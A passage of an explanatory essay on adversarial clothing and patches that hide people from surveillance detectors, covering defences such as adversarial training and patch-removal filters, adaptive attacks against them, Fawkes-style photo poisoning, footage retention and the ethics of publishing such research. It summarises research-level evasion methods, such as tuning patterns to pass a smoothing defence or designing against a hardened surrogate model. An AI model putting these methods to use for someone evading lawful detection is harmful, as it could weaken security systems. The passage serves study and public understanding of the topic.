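Changing clothes is more practical. The wearer can put on a plain jacket between two cameras so that their clothing no longer matches. *advPattern* objects that changing appearance attracts the attention of human supervisors, but a jacket is hardly suspicious in cold weather. The wearer has to put it on out of view, however, and it covers the adversarial pattern, so the next camera can detect them normally. Their bag, their shoes and the time between cameras may then link the two halves of the journey.

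A less conspicuous pattern makes the wearer somewhat harder to single out. When Hu and colleagues asked 93 people to rate pictures of T-shirts from 1 (not natural at all) to 7 (very natural), their 2023 adversarial camouflage scored 4.89. Two ordinary textures scored 5.05 and 6.08, and the other adversarial designs scored significantly lower than the camouflage. A guard has less reason to remember a camouflage shirt, and a search for camouflage should return people wearing ordinary camouflage too. But "camouflage top and matching trousers" is still a fairly specific description on a city street.

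When the team gave the optimiser more freedom, the pattern evaded the detector more often but looked less like ordinary camouflage. The version designed to evade Faster R-CNN evaded YOLOv3 in only 23% of digital tests. Someone wearing it past a mix of cameras would probably evade some of them but leave the others with several clear pictures of the same outfit.

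## Can surveillance vendors train their systems to resist published attacks?

A vendor can harden its software, which means changing it so that adversarial patterns no longer fool it. In laboratory tests, a hardened detector found nearly everyone who wore two of the best-known published garments. Hardened detectors do much worse against an adaptive attack, in which the designer knows the defence and redesigns the pattern to beat it. It is much less clear how often vendors harden the products they sell.

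### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training adds attacked pictures to those the detector learns from. At each step, the computer looks for the pattern that makes the current detector err most, then adjusts the detector so that it finds the person anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a photograph, $y$ the correct boxes, $\delta$ the pattern, $f_\theta$ the detector with weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ its error. The inner part is essentially the garment designer's optimization loop, which the vendor runs against its own detector.

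*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method to clothing. Training on small patches alone hardly helped, and the detector's AP on people in the 2022 texture by Hu and colleagues was still only 1.6 (a higher AP now means a stronger defence). Larger patches can make training collapse, perhaps because they cover so much of the person that the detector has little left to learn from. The team therefore combined patches on about half of the objects in the training pictures with noise across the whole picture, too faint for a human to notice. They placed each patch at random, because a detector that always saw it in the middle of the body could use it to locate the person.

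The researchers then used full access to the weights of the hardened detector, a Faster R-CNN, to design new patterns against it. The detector's average precision (AP) was 60.2 on the 2022 texture and 56.4 on the 2023 camouflage, while the ordinary version scored below 1 on both. On people without a pattern, AP fell only from 96.2 to 95.4. Training took 44 hours on eight consumer graphics cards. The hardened detector should run as fast as the ordinary one, since only the weights differ.

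YOLO detectors are harder to harden this way. Li and colleagues left them out because their method starts from a network already hardened on a large image collection, and no such network was available for YOLO. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, trained a YOLOv8 adversarially, but its original core lost so much accuracy on ordinary pictures that they replaced it. With the new core, the hardened YOLOv8 reached an AP of only 66 on people without a pattern, compared with 96 for a hardened Faster R-CNN. Many vendors use YOLO, and few would accept that accuracy in a product.

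A gentler form of training reduces accuracy less but also protects less. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) ran five rounds of tests with YOLOv10. In each round they optimised new patches against the current detector, then retrained it on pictures that contained them. The detector's AP on clean pictures stayed at 58 or 59, on a stricter scale than the one above. But when each round's training used only the latest patch, the patches still lowered the detectors' scores by an average of 10 points more than plain grey squares did. Including the patches from all earlier rounds restored part of the lost accuracy.

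If too many people in the training pictures carry a patch, the detector may treat the patch as part of a person and raise false alarms when no one is there. Bayer and colleagues therefore put patches on only a quarter of the people in their training pictures.

Hardening can also help attackers. Second-round patches, designed against a hardened detector, degraded 21 ordinary YOLO models more than first-round patches did. If a hardened model leaks, attackers gain a better surrogate for designing patches against other cameras.

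### Removing the pattern before detection

Another group of defences cleans the picture before it reaches the detector. The software searches for regions that resemble an adversarial pattern, then blanks, blurs or repaints them, so that the detector receives a picture of a person with a grey or smudged chest. Such a defence can be added to an existing product without retraining the detector, but it adds processing time to every picture.

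Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, ran the broadest comparison of these methods. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 kinds of patch, and pasted them into photographs from two standard collections to produce 94,000 pictures. They then tested 11 defences. The table shows seven of these defences, with the average AP for people across all detectors and the lowest AP in any test.

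| Defence | What it looks for | Average AP | Lowest AP | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 31 | | |
| NutNet | Parts that don't fit a learned model of ordinary pictures | 77 | 56 | 0.07 s |
| PAD | Regions that differ in meaning from their surroundings | 76 | 41 | about 30 s |
| NAPGuard | Patches, using a second detector trained to find them | 76 | 47 | 0.46 s |
| LGS | Sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, which it smooths | 72 | 30 | 0.83 s |
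| SAC | The outline of a patch, which it completes and removes | 61 | 21 | 0.04 s |
| Jedi | Regions whose pixel values are unusually disordered | 59 | 19 | 3.4 s |
| DIFFender | Parts that an image generator would paint differently | 56 | 12 | 12 s |

A camera that records 25 frames per second leaves 0.04 seconds to process each one. Only SAC comes close to that speed, though NutNet could process every other frame. PAD would still be processing one frame when the next 750 had arrived, so it might suit searches of stored video, but not live alarms.

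The defence that located patches most accurately was not the best at stopping attacks. NAPGuard's outlines matched the true patches far better than NutNet's, yet fewer attacks succeeded against NutNet. For an operator, the number of patch wearers the whole system finds is therefore more useful than a vendor's figure for how many patches it recognises.

Defences that clean the picture can also hide people who aren't trying to evade anything. In most of the tests by Zhang and colleagues, these defences lowered AP by only a point or so on ordinary photographs, but those photographs include few very loud outfits. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* tested simulated people wearing a random, harmless texture. An undefended Faster R-CNN reached an AP of 88.5 on them, but putting SAC in front of it lowered the AP to 48.5, presumably because SAC removed much of the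 person along with the print.

Two of the 11 defences in the comparison have a mathematical guarantee that no patch can defeat them, as long as the patches stay within a stated number and size. A shirt and trousers covered in a pattern would exceed the size limit, so the guarantee would not apply to them. With one patch per scene and YOLOv3 as the detector, the two defences reached APs of 68 and 69, compared with 87 for NutNet, which has no such guarantee.

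Zheng and colleagues also retrained three of the defences on part of their collection and tested them on two designs that weren't in it, the shirt patch of Xu and colleagues and the cloak pattern of Wu and colleagues. SAC's AP rose from 34 to 64 on the shirt patch and from 4 to 71 on the cloak pattern. NAPGuard gained about 21 points on each. Ad-YOLO gained 29 points on the shirt patch but only 4 on the cloak pattern. So a vendor could use a large library of published patterns to improve a defence against patterns outside it, at least in digital tests.

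### A printed patch in front of a phone

Zheng and colleagues then printed 30 kinds of patch and used an iPhone 16 Pro to photograph people with them, at five light levels and at angles from one side of the person to the other. They collected 540 frames, an average of 18 per patch, which is too few to say much about any single one.

Even without a defence, the attack weakened as the person moved away, with AP rising from 60 to 85. The paper gives this range as 0 to 9 metres, although it lists the tested distances as 3, 6 and 9 metres. The defences did better in bright light. They did worst when the person stood within 30 degrees of facing the camera, where their AP was 30 to 50 points lower than at other angles.

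In the paper's example scenes, LGS and NAPGuard both removed the printed patch, and the detector found the person again. PAD, one of the best methods in the digital test, did worse than several others. It found the patches but also tended to mistake people for patches and remove them. A vendor that chose a defence from digital scores alone could have installed one that helped the evader.

These were flat patches, and the team leaves clothes to future work.

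### When the designer knows the defence

An attacker can optimise a patch against a fixed defence. For example, LGS smooths regions with sharp changes, so the attacker can add a smoothness term to the loss and produce a patch that LGS leaves unchanged. Zheng and colleagues found that this bypassed LGS fairly easily. SAC was also easy to bypass.

Jedi and a related method, Zmask, held up better because they check for features that a patch seems to need to work. Zmask checks for unusually strong activity inside the detector, and a patch that avoids causing it also loses much of its effect.

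PAD and DIFFender resisted because the designer has trouble calculating useful gradients through them. PAD relies on a large, complicated model, and DIFFender includes random steps. *DisPatch* (2025), which also repaints pictures with an image generator, reports resilience to adaptive attacks too. Difficulty with gradients may only slow an attacker down, though, since a query-based attack needs no gradients.

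An evader on the street usually can't carry out an adaptive attack, because that requires knowing which defence the operator runs. Results for adaptive attacks therefore describe a worst case. They still matter to a vendor, because a product may stay in use for years and its software may leak.

### From square patches to whole outfits

Most of these defences assume that the pattern is a small object in a larger picture. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* tested larger patterns. One defence, which limits unusually strong signals inside the detector, clearly helped against patches of the usual size. The benefit disappeared when the researchers made the sides of the patch 1.5 times as long and designed it to counter that defence.

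Clothes cover even more of the body. Zhang and colleagues ran several defences on the original videos of the 2022 and 2023 garments by Hu and colleagues. The garments' designers had worked against an undefended Faster R-CNN, so this test resembles a vendor's response to clothes that are already on sale. The figures are AP for the wearers:

| Defence | 2022 texture | 2023 camouflage |
|---|---|---|
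| None | 0.2 | 5.9 |
| NAPGuard | 13.0 | 4.6 |
| LGS | 0.4 | 98.8 |
| Jedi | 80.4 | 92.9 |
| Adversarial training | 99.0 | 100.0 |

LGS, which smooths sharp regions, restored detection almost completely against one garment but didn't help against the other. NAPGuard, which is very good at finding square patches, helped little against either. Adversarial training defeated both garments, although the detector had seen only pictures with faint noise during that training, and no adversarial garments or patches. This is the best evidence that a vendor could make existing adversarial clothes ineffective without studying each one.

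Adversarial training protects a detector less once the clothing's designer has the trained model. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, two people wore sewn outfits and turned in front of a camera. An outfit designed against the ordinary Faster R-CNN hid its wearer from that detector in 96% of frames, but from an adversarially trained version in only 5%. An outfit designed against the adversarially trained version hid its wearer from it in 77% of frames.

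The team also designed one outfit against three models at once: the ordinary detector, the hardened one and one with the signal-limiting defence. The outfit hid the wearer in at least 65% of frames against each of the nine defences in the study, including seven it was not designed to beat. The wearer escaped detection exactly as often with SAC and NAPGuard as without them. The defences worked best when the wearer stood side-on, with less of the pattern in view. From the front, the outfit succeeded in more than 80% of frames against every defence.

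A garment designed on a public model is equivalent to the first outfit, which reached 5%. Reaching 77% requires a copy of the hardened detector, which a vendor has good reason to keep private. A designer could harden a public model and use it as a surrogate, but the study doesn't test whether an outfit designed on one hardened model also works against another.

Zhang and colleagues tried to close the remaining gap by combining adversarial training with a filter. The filter divides the picture into blocks of two by two pixels and measures the contrast within each. If the brightness values are $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ in the bottom row, the contrast from left to right is

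$$D=\tfrac{1}{2}(b+d-a-c)$$

and similar formulas cover the vertical and diagonal directions. On a scale from 0 to 1, a block with a bright left column (0.9) and a dark right column (0.1) gives a contrast of 0.8 in size, while a plain block gives zero. The software averages the result over neighbouring blocks and blurs any area above 0.17. It then repeats the process on coarser versions of the picture to catch larger shapes.

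A designer has to use low contrast to get past the filter, but adversarial training resists faint patterns best, so each defence covers the other's weakness. In digital tests, the strongest attacks made with full knowledge of both defences left an AP of 70 for the 2022 type of texture and 55 for the 2023 type of camouflage, compared with 16 and 5 for the filter alone.

The filter slows detection. The detector alone took 22.5 milliseconds per picture on a desktop graphics card, or about 44 pictures per second. With the full filter it took 56.8 milliseconds, or about 18 pictures per second, because it has to examine four versions of every picture. A single-scale version added less than a millisecond but protected less well.

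Nearly all the evidence on defences against whole garments comes from one laboratory at Tsinghua University, whose members also helped design the 2022 and 2023 garments. Because they know the attacks unusually well, their adaptive tests are more convincing than most. But nobody in these studies tested the defences on a low-resolution street camera. The hardened detector in the outfit study also did worse as the wearer moved away from the camera, probably because adversarial training had weakened its detection of small figures.

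### Comparing models or frames

A vendor can also run two different detectors and raise an alarm if either finds a person. If a garment hides its wearer from each detector in 80% of frames and the detectors' errors are independent, it hides the wearer from both in 64%. As with several cameras, the gain is smaller if the detectors tend to miss the person in the same frames. Adding the second detector roughly doubles the computing work, and the system produces the false alarms of both.

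Combining successive frames requires fewer extra resources, since a tracker already stores them. *AdvSerial* describes a driving system that combines frames and camera views. The system filtered out older patterns, whose effect varied from frame to frame, but not the paper's own pattern, whose effect was more consistent.

### How quickly vendors adapted to face masks

Vendors have already had to adapt to something that people wear. When the Covid-19 pandemic began, face recognition software had to process millions of masked faces, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measured the effect. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) tested pre-pandemic algorithms on ordinary photographs with masks added digitally. Even the best of the 89 commercial algorithms had error rates between 5% and 50%, according to Security Sales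 & Integration's *Face Masks Disrupt Facial Recognition Algorithms, NIST Study Finds* (2020).

The same team followed its July report with a second, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (2020), in November, which added 65 newer algorithms by ID Tech Wire's count. NIST announced that some developers had cut their error rates by up to a factor of ten. The best algorithms now erred on 2.4% to 5% of masked faces, according to Help Net Security's *Face recognition software making progress at recognizing masked faces*. The new algorithms had all arrived after mid-March, so this improvement took at most about eight months.

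The average vendor improved far less, cutting error rates by around a quarter, according to Biometric Update's *Face biometrics accuracy identifying mask wearers improves in latest NIST FRVT report*. If a garment hid its wearer in 80% of frames and vendors cut that rate by the same proportions, the fastest would bring it down to 8% and the average one only to 60%.

Masks are also an easier problem than adversarial clothing. They were everywhere, so every customer noticed the failures and every vendor could collect examples or draw masks onto old photographs. Adversarial garments are rare, and their designers may respond to an update with a new pattern, whereas nobody redesigned masks to defeat the next version of the software. The mask results therefore show how fast vendors can adapt when most of their customers need them to, and that speed is probably close to the upper limit for adversarial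 clothing.

### Why a vendor might wait

None of the studies discussed here tests a commercial surveillance product before and after its vendor retrained it on a published garment, so they can't show how quickly vendors respond. *PBCAT* has the closest link to industry, because two of its seven researchers work for Huawei, which has sold surveillance equipment, but the detectors they hardened were public research models. The US military's research agency, DARPA, has also funded work on defences through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme. Vendors can use methods from this kind of research, but we can't tell from it what software their cameras run.

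Vendors have understandable reasons to be slow to train their systems against published attacks. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a shop's cameras in a day, and two of them wear adversarial clothes. A hardened detector finds both, but misses an extra 0.1% of everybody else, or about 100 people. If the shop uses the cameras to count customers, the hardened version is worse. A prison or a border post might make the opposite choice, because a single person getting through matters far more there.

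Hardware is another obstacle, because many cameras run their detector on a small built-in processor with little room for a second model or a filter that examines each picture four times. Adversarial training avoids that problem, but small models probably have less spare capacity to learn from attacked pictures without losing accuracy on normal ones.

Even a good defence protects only the cameras that receive it, and some cameras run old models. The Flock camera's YOLOv5-type model, for instance, is several generations old. Vendors have to retest an updated model on many kinds of scene, and some operators may put off updating a system that seems to work. Operators that can search their stored footage again later also have less need to update quickly.

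However, a vendor could respond to a popular garment at little cost. It could buy one, photograph it and add the pictures to its next training run. It could also train a small model to recognise that specific print and alert a guard, so that the garment would draw attention to its wearer. Vendors would most likely do this if a pattern sold in the tens of thousands or appeared in the news next to a vendor's name, since they would then have more reason to respond than in the shop example.

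### What European law will require

In the European Union, some vendors will soon be legally required to consider such attacks. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses, and it lists adversarial examples among the threats makers must address where appropriate.

This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but lawmakers postponed it. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* says that those uses include some in biometrics, law enforcement and border management, and that the delay is meant to give time for the technical standards vendors will need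 to apply the rules.

If those standards only require a vendor to show that its detector finds people in known garments, adversarial training might be enough. If they require the detector to withstand patterns that a tester designs against the product itself, none of the defences described here would reliably pass. Software that only counts shoppers may not qualify as high-risk, in which case Article 15 would not require its vendor to pass either test.

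## Can a garment protect against software that does not exist yet?

A software update affects more than future walks past a camera. An operator who has kept old footage can run the new software on that too, and the people in the recording can't go back and change their clothes. This leads to a general argument against relying on adversarial clothing:

1. The evader fixes the pattern at the moment of walking past the camera.
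2. The operator keeps the footage.
3. The operator can run any later model on it.
4. The evader can test the pattern only on models that exist now.
5. A single later model that succeeds undoes the protection.

If all of this is true, the pattern has to defeat every model that anyone ever runs on the recording. A better pattern may last longer, but the operator can always try another model on the same recording later.

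Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) developed this argument in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* for photographs that people post online. Some steps of the argument are weaker when applied to clothing.

### Poisoned photographs

Fawkes, a free program from the University of Chicago, makes changes to a photograph that are too small to see but cause a face recogniser to extract the wrong features. A company that collects these photographs from the web stores the wrong features under the user's name, so its software finds no match under that name when a street camera later films the user's real face. Researchers call this data poisoning. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), who created Fawkes, reported at least 95% protection, and complete success against services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. The test on these commercial services used only 50 images, according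 to NDTV.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on pictures of 530 celebrities. In each run they altered all the "online" pictures of one celebrity, then counted how often a recogniser misidentified that person's unaltered pictures. The tools worked against one older recogniser, with error rates of 55% to 77%, compared with 8% for unprotected people.

The team then ran the public tools on pictures of 265 other people and trained the recogniser to extract similar features from the altered and original versions of each face. Afterwards, it recognised people who used the tools as reliably as everybody else. Ben Zhao, one of the creators of Fawkes, had told his department's news site, UChicago CS, that such training would fail because a company wouldn't know which pictures were altered. The team avoided that problem by altering the pictures themselves. They also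 trained a detector that spotted altered pictures with over 99% accuracy, so using such a tool could itself draw attention.

An operator can also wait for a better model. LowKey fooled all the standard face recognisers in the study, but when the team built a new one from CLIP, LowKey raised its error rate to only 16%, about twice the normal rate.

These face tests show less about the effect of time than they seem to, because the tools mostly failed on models that their designers hadn't used, a problem evaders already face. The first version of Fawkes failed on nearly every recogniser, including older ones. The second version, from April 2021, failed on MagFace, which had appeared a month earlier. LowKey and CLIP both date from January 2021.

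A separate experiment in the same paper tests the effect of time more directly. The team added faint noise to ordinary photographs to fool four image classifiers that were current in 2015, then tested the altered photographs on later classifiers. The last column below shows the drop in accuracy divided by the original accuracy.

| Classifier | Date | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy on attacked pictures | Share of accuracy lost |
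|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | December 2015 | 76% | 8% | 89% |
| Dual Path Network | July 2017 | 80% | 25% | 69% |
| WSL-ResNeXt | May 2018 | 85% | 49% | 42% |
| SSL-ResNeXt | May 2019 | 82% | 26% | 68% |
| ResNeSt | April 2020 | 79% | 38% | 52% |
| ViT | October 2020 | 83% | 57% | 31% |

The attack weakened unevenly against newer models. The model from May 2019 was much easier to fool than the one from a year earlier, so an update can occasionally help the evader. However, an operator with stored footage can choose whichever model works best. ViT still lost almost a third of its accuracy after five years, so the paper overstates the decline when it describes the attack as nearly ineffective against later models.

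### Fawkes and Microsoft

Fawkes also stopped working against Microsoft's Azure service for a time. In early 2021 its creators noticed that Azure had begun to recognise people in altered pictures. "We don't know what happened," said Emily Wenger, one of the creators, according to NDTV. BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026) says the researchers reported evidence of adversarial training against Fawkes. Microsoft could instead have changed its model for an unrelated reason, but Fawkes users would have lost their protection either way.

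The creators updated Fawkes so that it fooled Azure again, and Wenger called the contest a "cat-and-mouse arms race". Radiya-Dixit and colleagues reject that description, because an update can't change pictures that a company has already collected. In their test, a recogniser misidentified people every time if all their pictures had gone through the new version of Fawkes, but 6% of the time if half had gone through the old version. People had downloaded the program more than 500,000 times by April 2021. According to BGR, it has had no update since May 2022.

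### What carries over to clothing

Fawkes corrupts the pictures that a recogniser learns from or stores for comparison. A garment changes only the picture that the software is examining, which gives the wearer some advantages. A recogniser can defeat Fawkes by matching new pictures to one unaltered photograph online, but such a photograph doesn't help a person detector find a body in a patterned shirt. A garment that fails exposes its wearer in one recording, whereas if Fawkes fails, every camera connected to that recogniser can identify the user.

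Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that attacks at the moment of recognition favour the evader, because the operator has to commit to a defence first and the evader can adapt to it. This is true of a live camera, whose software is already installed when the evader gets dressed, although the evader usually can't examine it. Once the operator stores the video, the order reverses, because the evader can no more change the recording than a posted photograph, while the operator can analyse it with newer software.

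The risk from later software depends on what the garment hid. If new software finds a body in ten-year-old footage, the operator learns that somebody was there, which a guard could have seen at the time. The operator still has to connect that body to a name. If the face was clear, existing face recognition could already have done so. Better software can make more use of weak detail, but it can't recover detail that the camera never recorded. Future software is therefore most dangerous to the wearer when the face or gait is recognisable in principle but too small, dark or blurred for today's software.

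Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021) surveyed tools against face recognition in *SoK* and found none that protects people in the long term as the software evolves. They judge that tools which disguise a face at the moment of recognition offer "only one-time protection", partly because operators may add newly identified pictures to their databases, so one successful match can lead to others. According to the survey, the US border agency adds photographs of foreign travellers in this way.

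*DivTrackee versus DynTracker* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with altered photographs posted online. The tracking software starts with one picture of the target and adds every new match to its database, so each recognised picture helps it find the next. Against this method, a leading protection tool hid its user in fewer than 20% of pictures. Varying the alterations more helped considerably, because one recognised picture then revealed less about the others. A garment worn on every outing carries the same risk, since one recognised image of the wearer could help the software find the rest.

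### What today's tests can predict

Nobody can test a shirt on a future detector, and testing it on many current ones is a limited substitute. *Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (2026), which describes another tool for altering photographs, reports an average protection rate of about 96% on eight face recognisers. It treats them as unseen because the designers hadn't used them, but all eight already existed.

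A designer could estimate roughly how long a pattern lasts by tuning it on detectors from 2021 and counting how many later ones it defeats. The patches that Bagley and colleagues designed on YOLOv2 provide a partial test. Only the larger versions of YOLOv5, which appeared several years later, resisted them well, so the size of the model mattered more than its age in that case. The nearest equivalent for whole outfits is a simulated test in which AdvTiles, designed on YOLOv8, evaded the newer YOLO26 in most images.

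Some protections that seem vulnerable to future methods are already vulnerable to existing ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) tested tools that alter artists' pictures to stop image generators from copying their style. The most successful ways around them used only techniques older than the tools, so more thorough testing at the start would have revealed the weakness.

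### Surviving four updates

Suppose that a pattern works today and has a 70% chance of surviving each update to the software. This figure is invented, since no study has measured it for clothing. If the updates are independent of one another, the chance of surviving four is

$$0.7^4\approx 0.24$$

or about 24%. How many updates the pattern has to survive depends on how long the operator keeps the footage. With one update a year, the chances are as follows:

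| Footage kept for | Updates in that time | Chance that the pattern still works at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 31 days | Usually none | 97% |
| 1 year | 1 | 70% |
| 4 years | 4 | 24% |
| 10 years | 10 | 3% |

If footage is kept for 31 days, the chance of a software update in that time is about 8.5%. An update defeats the pattern in 30% of cases, so the pattern has about a 97% chance of still working at the end of the period. If the vendor updated its software every month instead, there would usually be one update even in this short a period, and the chance would fall to about 70%.

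Real updates are unlikely to be independent. A pattern that has survived three updates may exploit a weakness that the vendor's models share, which would make it more likely to survive the fourth. In the extreme case, 70% of patterns survive every update and the rest fail at the first, so the chance of survival stays at 70% however long the operator keeps the footage. A complete change of model could lower that chance. An operator can also run several vendors' models on the same recording, so footage kept for ten years may be analysed far more than ten times.

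### How long the footage lasts

Deleting the footage ends the risk from future software, provided that no copies exist. The Metropolitan Police can keep video from its live facial recognition cameras for at most 31 days, with exceptions for cases such as criminal evidence. In China, a State Council regulation in force since April 2025 requires operators of systems that record video for public security to keep footage for at least 30 days. After that, they must delete footage that has served its purpose, which allows them to keep the rest.

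A retention limit of about a month protects most people who walk past a camera, but it offers less protection to people of interest to an investigator, because their footage is the most likely to be kept longer under an exception. The wearer can't check whether the operator has deleted the video. Bystanders may also have filmed the same street on their phones, and a police retention limit doesn't apply to their footage.

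Some footage survives for decades, and police will apply new software to it if the crime is serious enough. The television presenter Jill Dando was shot dead outside her London home in 1999, and her murder is still unsolved. Detectives are re-examining the original, 27-year-old CCTV footage from Putney Bridge station because enhancement technology has improved, according to Hits Radio's *Detectives taking fresh look at evidence in Jill Dando murder case*. The police say that this shouldn't be taken as a significant line of inquiry, and nobody in the case is known to have worn an adversarial pattern.

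Cost discourages operators from doing this to everyone. A hypothetical city with 1,000 cameras, each recording two megabits per second, would produce 8.76 million hours of video a year, filling about 7,900 terabytes. If one graphics card can analyse ten hours of video in an hour, analysing the whole year would take 876,000 hours of computing. Checking three hours of video from 20 cameras around a single demonstration would take six hours. Cost therefore wouldn't stop an investigator who knows where and when to look.

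### An hour's protection or ten years'

Some harms of surveillance can only happen at the time of filming. A person on a police watchlist who passes live facial recognition cameras without an alert avoids being stopped that day, and a better model next year can't change that. The same goes for someone who wants to avoid an alarm in a shop or an automated report of suspicious behaviour. These people only need a pattern that works on the current software for perhaps an hour.

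If a software update defeats a shirt, its designer can also issue a new pattern for later outings, just as Fawkes was updated to protect new photographs. But the wearer first has to learn of the update, and can't tell by looking at a camera that its software has changed.

The security expert Bruce Schneier raised this problem on his blog in August 2026, in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*. He suspects that these clothes are mostly "security theater". He sees no reason to trust them without serious testing, and even a tested garment may fail against the next version of the software. The classifier experiment suggests that patterns often lose their effect gradually, so a recently tested garment may well still work after an update. But a wearer who can't tell which version is running can't know whether the garment still works.

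Schneier also fears that people will wrongly trust the clothes to protect them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues make the same point about photographs, warning that people who would otherwise have posted none may post them because they trust the tool, and end up with less privacy. Wenger told The Chicago Maroon that some press coverage had made Fawkes seem more powerful than it is. Someone who trusts an adversarial shirt might similarly attend a protest with their face uncovered.

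That mistake is most serious for people who need protection for ten years, such as a protester who fears that a future government will search old footage for its opponents. A successful test today is weak evidence that a garment will protect them later, and a new pattern next month can't protect them in video already archived. They are safer if the camera never records their face, or if the operator actually deletes the footage. Wearing a mask or taking a different route doesn't depend on a flaw in one generation of software, although later software might still recognise a masked person by their gait.

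## Does publishing attacks help dissidents or surveillance vendors more?

Most public knowledge of adversarial clothing comes from research papers, which vendors can read as easily as protesters can. If vendors use those papers to harden their cameras, the research may harm the protesters it seems to help. But if researchers kept their results secret, people trying to evade surveillance couldn't learn which garments fail, while vendors and armed forces could continue the same work in private.

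### Attackers and defenders

Research papers usually call the evader the attacker. Bagley and colleagues call the person wearing a patch the "adversary", and one reason they give for their work is to improve countermeasures. Their example is a pedestrian whose patch could make them undetectable to a self-driving car. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also use the term for people who alter their own photographs, but note that the "defender" in their paper is the party trying to breach those people's privacy.

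In *Adversarial for Good?*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) tried to measure how common this outlook is. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required papers in 2020 to include a statement about their wider impact. The team searched the titles of all 1,918 accepted papers for terms such as "robust" and "attack", then picked out the 91 that dealt with attacks on models or defences against them. Of the 88 with an impact statement, 62 treated resistance to attack as good in itself, whatever the model was for. Thirty-eight statements portrayed attackers as bad and defenders as good, 8 rejected that view, and 42 took no clear position.

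These statements are weak evidence of what researchers believe, because 58 of them mostly repeated the paper's conclusions. The sample also covers machine learning in general, and some clothing papers state a privacy purpose. Still, the finding may help explain why evaders have so few tested tools. A researcher who wants to improve robustness can stop once an attack exposes a weakness, and has little reason to test whether the shirt would work for a stranger on a street. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) also reports that most work in the field does not prioritize socially beneficial uses.

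### From conference papers to surveillance patents

Vendors already draw on academic research about recognising people. *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 19,000 papers from 1990 to 2020 from CVPR, one of the main computer-vision conferences, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. According to Nature Asia's press release on the study (2025), the number of papers that contributed to surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. In a random sample of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about people.

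The papers often obscure this by referring to people as "objects". Abeba Birhane, one of the researchers, told Trinity College Dublin that the usual account is that only a small part of computer vision research is harmful, but the team found "pervasive and normalised surveillance".

The fivefold rise is in the number of papers, and the field grew a great deal over those decades, so it may overstate how far researchers' interests shifted. "Data about people" is also a broader category than surveillance, and could include software that measures how a patient walks. A patent that cites a paper isn't necessarily a product. Still, the study does show that surveillance patents often cite papers from this conference, where Hu and colleagues later presented both their 2022 texture and their 2023 camouflage.

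Surveillance companies also help pay for these conferences. In *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, Garcia and Katirai (2026) listed 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored CVPR or either of two similar conferences between 2004 and 2024. They searched the sponsors' websites, news reports and six public databases, and found military or surveillance work by 206 of them (44%). About 30% of those 206 did not advertise that work.

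One of Garcia and Katirai's cases shows how a vendor can benefit from well-meant research. A workshop at the 2020 European Conference on Computer Vision, where Xu's and Wu's groups both presented their shirts, ran a contest to make face recognition less biased by gender and skin colour. The contest had 151 participants and more than 1,800 entries. AnyVision, an Israeli face recognition company whose systems operate in the Occupied Palestinian Territory, provided the €2,000 in prize money. Garcia and Katirai argue that a company whose software monitors Arab communities has its own reasons to want that software to work well on people who aren't white.

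A garment study could help a vendor in a similar way, by showing where its detector is weak. However, sponsorship shows only that a company is interested in the research. Garcia and Katirai acknowledge that they can't establish from their data that sponsorship led to any particular use.

### Military funding

Armed forces directly fund some of the clothing research. The US Air Force Office of Scientific Research supported Bagley and colleagues. The Foundation of the Chinese Academy of Military Science supported the heated T-shirt by Long and colleagues, several of whom work at the academy. In the NeurIPS sample, 32 of the 91 papers had military funding.

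Long and colleagues nevertheless present their shirt as privacy protection, and they cite Kalluri's study. An army could use such work to hide its soldiers from enemy drones and to find enemy soldiers who hide the same way. Hiding soldiers requires patterns that work, so military funding doesn't by itself make a paper more useful to vendors than to evaders. But the funding suggests that some of this research would continue even if universities stopped publishing it.

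### What a vendor can do with a published attack

To use a published attack, a vendor needs computers to rerun it and engineers who can understand the paper. Large vendors have both, and they know which detector they want to protect.

After the release of the photo-altering program Fawkes, Clearview AI's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said the company could use it to get better at deciphering altered images. The University of Chicago's *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software* reports both his claim and Ben Zhao's rebuttal, which experiments by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues later contradicted. Clearview has also been developing software to sharpen blurred faces and fill in what a mask hides, according to the privacy association IAPP.

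Zhao's team expected companies to adapt, but argued that such tools would still make face recognition harder and more expensive to use without people's consent. That argument is weaker for clothing, because a vendor can cheaply respond to a popular garment.

### The case for attacks

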